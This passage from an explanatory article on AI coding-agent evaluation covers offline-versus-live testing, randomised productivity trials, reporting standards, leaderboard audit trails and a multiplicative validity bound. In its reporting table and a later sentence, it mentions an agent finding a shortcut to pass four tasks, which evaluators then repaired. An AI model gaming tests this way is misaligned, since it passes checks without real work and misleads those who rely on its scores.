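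*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging leaderboards by how well their rankings forecast rankings on unseen tasks. This would give benchmark designers a reason to care about transfer, but the paper does not test the proposal empirically. Accurate forecasts of other benchmark results would still not be enough for the company, because several benchmarks can differ from real work in the same ways.

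### When an update can skip the live test

The company will keep changing its agent, and a pilot for every new prompt would be expensive. Product teams usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out when an offline score is good enough for a team to skip the A/B test.

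The team needs a record of similar past changes, with the effect of each on the offline score and on users. Agreement between the offline judge and human graders isn't enough, because a support agent's replies may become more accurate, and be scored correctly, without any more customers getting their problem solved. The record needs to cover more than one change, because the team can't tell from a single pair of numbers how closely the two effects are linked.

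Measurement error makes the link between offline and online effects look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's illustrations, the true offline effects explain 60% of the variance in the true online effects, but error accounts for 20% of the variance in the offline estimates and half of the variance in the online ones. The squared correlation between the estimates would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. Subtracting the known error variances recovers the stronger relationship.

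Suppose the team in this example accepts a 10% risk that a change it ships without an A/B test doesn't help users. It can then ship changes that raise the offline score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. These rules settle only 20% of changes, and the rest still need an A/B test. The calculation also assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution and that the next change is of the same kind as the past ones. Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within each kind. Schultzberg constructs an example in which offline and online effects are unrelated within each of two kinds of change, yet the squared correlation for both together is 0.81. The team should therefore not use its record of prompt edits to decide whether to switch models without an A/B test.

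A biased judge can reverse the sign of an effect. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points because the judge is three points less likely to mark correct answers as correct when they come from the new version.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked. Although both measurements were fairly precise, the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. Shipping a headline without a live test would have required its rating to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have needed a test. This doesn't show that offline judges fail in general, because clarity and clicks are different things, but it does show that a precise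 score can be nearly useless for predicting an outcome.

Other results are more encouraging. *A/B Agent* (2026) compared a judge's scores for an agent's proposed product strategies with the results of online A/B tests. The correlation was 0.668 for the overall score, and the judge would score a helpful strategy above a harmful one about 87% of the time. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports improvements in both offline simulations and online tests, with higher customer satisfaction for five deployed agents. But teams probably don't deploy agents that look bad offline, so five successes can't show how many good agents offline testing would screen out.

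Once a team starts shipping changes without live tests, it stops collecting the evidence that justified doing so. Users or products may change, and the offline score may stop reflecting users' experience without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends still sending a random share of the changes that pass the offline rule to an A/B test. The company could, for example, run a small pilot for one in five of the updates that pass its evaluation.

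### From fixed bugs to useful results

An agent that fixes many tickets may still not save the company any time, because engineers have to check its patches, explain what went wrong and sometimes start again. To measure the overall effect, the company can randomly assign incoming tickets to an engineer with the agent or to an engineer alone, then compare the hours spent. If the time per ticket has a standard deviation of three hours, detecting an average saving of one hour with 80% probability takes about 140 tickets in each group.

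METR ran a trial like this with the coding tools of early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are far behind current agents, so the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is still a good reason to record hours instead of asking engineers whether the agent helped.

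In METR's follow-up, some developers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial would underestimate AI's benefit. The company can avoid this by randomising every incoming ticket instead of letting engineers choose which ones to include.

Larger studies without random assignment can follow the effects further. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared matched developers before and after adoption. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, and the cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

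The gains were smaller at stages closer to the finished product. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding activity came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) puts the increase in releases at 20%. The discrepancy is unexplained, but in both accounts releases grew far less than commits. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces but no rise in total use. They attribute the pattern to steps that still depend on people. Matching can't rule out other differences between developers who adopt AI and those who don't, but such differences wouldn't easily explain why the effect shrinks at each later stage.

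A coding benchmark that measures whether a patch works can be right about that even if the patch then waits two weeks for a review, so these findings don't show that coding benchmarks are invalid. If the company's pilot had matched the prediction but a randomised trial had found no time saved, the engineers would do better to look for delays in checking and release before blaming the tasks or the grader. The agent could also be worth having even if it fixed fewer tickets than predicted, because its failed attempts might save time by helping engineers find the bug.

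## Reporting a result with its limits

The company now has five success rates for its agent:

| Success rate | 95% interval | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% to 78% | Passes on 100 public bugs, with the original scaffold and budget |
| 55% | 43% to 67% | Passes on the 40 fresh tasks, with the product's scaffold and budget |
| 47% | 29% to 65% | Fresh tasks the agent really fixed, after correction for grader errors |
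| 36% | 17% to 55% | The prediction for customers' mix of small and multi-file fixes |
| 22% | 15% to 31% | Customers' tickets the agent fixed in the pilot |

If a report included only the first row, every number in it would be correct, but a manager would reasonably compare the 70% with the 60% threshold and approve the agent.

The drops between rows don't measure the size of each fault. The 55% comes from different tasks, a different scaffold and a larger budget, so the 15-point drop from 70% isn't the effect of memorised fixes alone.

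The company may draw this conclusion:

> With this model version and configuration, the agent fixes far fewer than 60% of customers' tickets like those in the pilot when it gets one attempt per ticket.

Two other conclusions are tempting, but the evidence doesn't support them:

- **"The evaluation overstated the agent's real success rate by 14 points."** The pilot and the set of fresh tasks were both small, and the interval for that difference includes zero.
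- **"The agent would waste our engineers' time."** The managers assumed that the agent would pay for itself at a 60% success rate, but nobody has measured the hours.

### What the report should contain

Someone at another company may want to know whether the result applies to their own bugs. They need at least the following:

| Item | The company's entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and target setting | At least 60% of next quarter's customer tickets, one attempt each | To see what the score is meant to predict |
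| Tasks and their dates | 100 public bugs, 40 of them fixed after the model's training cutoff | To judge whether the model could have memorised the fixes |
| Trials per task | Ten, with intervals calculated across tasks | To avoid mistaking 1,000 trials for 1,000 tasks |
| Configuration | Model version, run dates, scaffold, prompts, tools, network access, safeguards, token budget, memory, operating system | To compare it with their own |
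| Grader | Version of the tests; 20% false accepts and 5% false rejects, from 120 hand-graded patches | To correct the score |
| Share of trials graded | 400 of 400 fresh-task trials | To rule out failures that the grader never saw |
| Transcripts | Those of the 120 hand-graded patches | To check how the agent passed |
| Exclusions | None; four tasks repaired and rerun after the agent found a shortcut | To see whether the scoring rule changed the result |
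| Transfer test | 100 tickets; 36% predicted, 22% fixed | To have direct evidence from real work, or know that there is none |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has a shorter list of minimum configuration requirements. Developers must describe the prompting, the sampling strategy (such as pass@1), and any tools, scaffold or fine-tuning. They need to report time or token limits only for full compliance. For agents, those limits belong in the minimum requirements, because a larger budget can change which model scores highest, as it did in the company's scaffold experiment.

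Grader error rates are often missing from published work. William Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* surveys 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, and five of the 55 had no ratings of their own to check, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

The omission can hide a very bad grader. Caban cites a study in which a grader that searched for expected phrases had a Cohen's kappa of 0.049 with each of two human annotators, who had a kappa of 0.835 with each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

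In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that test suites, thresholds and grading rules are part of the evidence for a decision, so auditors should be able to inspect them. They note that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate models with standardised protocols but specifies little about what those protocols should contain. Companies therefore can't rely on the law to specify what they should report.

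### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

They then checked the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, which ask for a single answer. For each paper, an auditor scored five areas as 0 for absent, 0.5 for partial or 1 for disclosed. The averages were:

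| Area | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Mean score** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. None identified its computing environment by a digest, a code calculated from the environment's exact contents. Several instead gave a name, which a maintainer can later attach to different contents. A provider can also switch a model name to a newer version without notice, so a report should give the date of each run.

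The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is only a rough guide. One person scored all the papers in a single pass, using abstracts and code repositories for two of the agent papers because the full text didn't load. The cost scores also look inconsistent. One static paper on the programming benchmark MBPP got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got zero even though it reported training time. If MBPP's cost score were also zero, the static average would fall to 0.59.

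Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold field, which static papers don't have, pulls down the agent average. Their numbers don't support this, as the agent average would be 0.36 without that field. The difference between agent and static papers comes from the other fields, mainly version details, cost and failure counts.

Most of these papers are several years old, and they introduce benchmarks rather than report the latest scores. But a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that recent reporting has many of the same gaps. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

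Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures come from structured records compiled by software and volunteers, so a setting that appears only in a paper's text may count as missing.

Disclosure also doesn't guarantee quality. An evaluation could get full marks from Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who acknowledge this limit, and still use tasks whose fixes the model had memorised.

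### An audit trail for leaderboards

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for anyone who publishes scores: no leaderboard without an audit trail. The article appeared in November, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, has accepted it. The trail would state:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which details the tests require but the task descriptions leave out
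- what the maintainers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

The last item would have helped the company's managers most, because they would have seen 55% beside the 70%.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without a label for every task. A reader who wants a model's score without the tasks OpenAI judged broken therefore doesn't know which to leave out.

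The rule would also apply to developers' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it built or checked the tasks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain comes from better software engineering, leaked answers or lenient tests.

An audit trail isn't much use if readers only see the headline score. OpenAI and Anthropic already mention signs of memorisation in notes to some of their coding scores, as Ganhotra observes, but they still publish those scores. The second score should therefore appear next to the headline score, not in a footnote. Ganhotra's list describes the benchmark, so readers also need the configuration of each run.

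Maintainers and critics may disagree about whether something is a fault, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) has a sensible way to record this. Its audit found that at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, behave differently from their descriptions. The paper reported faults to the maintainers of three benchmarks, while a fourth project doesn't accept outside reports. A public log records the maintainers' replies, including their reasons if they contest a finding. If they don't reply, the log records the date and doesn't count silence as agreement. The paper also recommends disclosing deliberate simplifications where the agent will read them.

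### Cost, confidentiality and leaked tasks

Reporting the settings takes little work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines for two open-source agent projects so that each run saves its settings and costs to a file. Automatic saving is more likely to last than a form that people fill in by hand. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists duplicate work across teams and that few developers have adopted this kind of documentation. A leaderboard could require the file with every submission and show which fields are empty, without running any models itself.

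The items that need people take the most time. Hand-grading took the company's engineers about 22 hours, and the pilot took longer. A team making a minor, reversible decision can reasonably skip the pilot, as long as it writes "no transfer test" in the report.

Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold information, because customers' tickets may contain account details and transcripts may contain private code. Removing names isn't always enough, and removing too much can make a bug impossible to understand. The company could instead let an outside reviewer read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of errors found. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than relying on the company's word alone. The company can usually publish the number of tasks, their dates and sources, and the grader's error rates.

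Publishing tasks can also spoil them for later use, because developers may train new models on the text. Removing the reference fixes doesn't prevent this if the transcripts are public, since a successful transcript contains a fix. The company's 100 tasks come from public projects, so listing them adds little risk. The pilot tickets are worth protecting, because the company can use them to test its next model.

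A reasonable compromise is to keep the current tickets private until newer ones replace them, then publish the old ones. Until then, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. When it releases the tickets, outsiders can recalculate the hash to confirm that the files haven't changed.

One item in Ganhotra's audit trail carries a similar risk. If maintainers disclose that a hidden test expects a function called get_annotation, a model trained on the disclosure can pass the task when an equally capable older model fails it. The maintainers should also add the name to the task description or drop the task, and in either case start a new series of scores.

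### Multiplying the errors into one number

Reports with this much detail are hard to compare, so a single measure of quality would be convenient. Caban proposed one in August 2026 in *Measurement Without Validity*:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

Each V runs from 0 to 1. V₁ measures how well the mix of tasks matches the intended one. V₂ measures how closely an agent's results with simulated users match its results with real users. V₃ measures how closely the grader agrees with an independent human reference, after allowing for chance agreement. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, the product is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42.

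In the model, several moderate faults can together leave a score with little value, which a list of separate checks can obscure. Excellence at one stage also can't make up for failure at another. If all the tasks were of the wrong kind, the company would learn little about its customers' tickets even from perfect tests.

Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound rather than a proved theorem, and doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark. One reason is that V₃ is undefined for a fixed rule, such as a set of unit tests, unless someone compares its verdicts with human grades. Some of the other inputs are also loose substitutes, including two values of V₁ that don't measure how far the mix of tasks is from the intended one. The value of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from the 38% of airline tasks that a do-nothing agent passed, and the value of 0.59 for SWE-bench comes from the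 41% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that stricter tests changed.

The company has hand grades, so it can try the formula. Small fixes make up 67.5% of the fresh tasks but 40% of customers' tickets. The two mixes differ by 27.5 percentage points, so V₁ is about 0.73. V₂ is 1 because there were no simulated customers. V₃ is 0.74, the kappa between the tests and the hand grades. The product of the three values is about 0.54.

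Caban advises against using a score for consequential decisions without independent validation if the product is 0.50 or lower, and recommends redesigning the evaluation if it is 0.30 or lower. The company's 0.54 is just high enough to avoid both warnings, yet the agent's 55% pass rate on the fresh tasks was two and a half times its success rate in the pilot. The product is only an upper limit, so 0.54 doesn't establish that the evaluation is valid. Managers also can't use it to predict how many tickets the agent will fix.

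Multiplying can mislead for three reasons. First, errors can cancel. With the company's tests, an agent that really fixes 80% of bugs also passes 80% of trials, because there are as many false accepts as false rejects. The average score is right, but V₃ is 0.75.

Second, errors can overlap. Suppose 20% of tasks are unrealistic and 20% have faulty tests. Multiplying gives a validity, meaning the share of tasks with neither fault, of 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. The actual share is 80% if the same tasks have both faults, which is above the supposed upper limit, and only 60% if no task has both. Caban assumes that the stages fail independently, but an unclear bug report can easily produce both an unrealistic task and a faulty test.

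Third, the three values have no common scale. V₁ compares proportions of tasks, while the other two are different kinds of agreement statistic. A V₁ of 0.73 matters a great deal if the agent is much worse at multi-file fixes than single-file ones, but not at all if it is equally good at both. The value of V₃ itself depends on the agent. With the same error rates, the company's tests have a kappa of 0.75 for an agent that fixes 80% of bugs and 0.42 for one that fixes 10%.

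Correcting each error in its own units avoids much of this. Correcting for the grader's error rates lowered the estimated share of bugs fixed from 55% to 47%, and correcting for the mix of tickets lowered it to 36%. Either correction could have raised the estimate. If two errors overlap, the engineers can repair one and recalculate the other, as they did after closing the shortcut.

Another company can also use the agent's corrected success rates, which are 60% on small fixes and 20% on multi-file ones. If 80% of its tickets need small fixes and the rest need multi-file ones, it can estimate an overall success rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. It couldn't calculate this from a total validity of 0.54. The estimate would still leave out anything that nobody measured, such as how often the agent can fix a bug from a vague report, so the first company's report should list those gaps next to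 the success rates.
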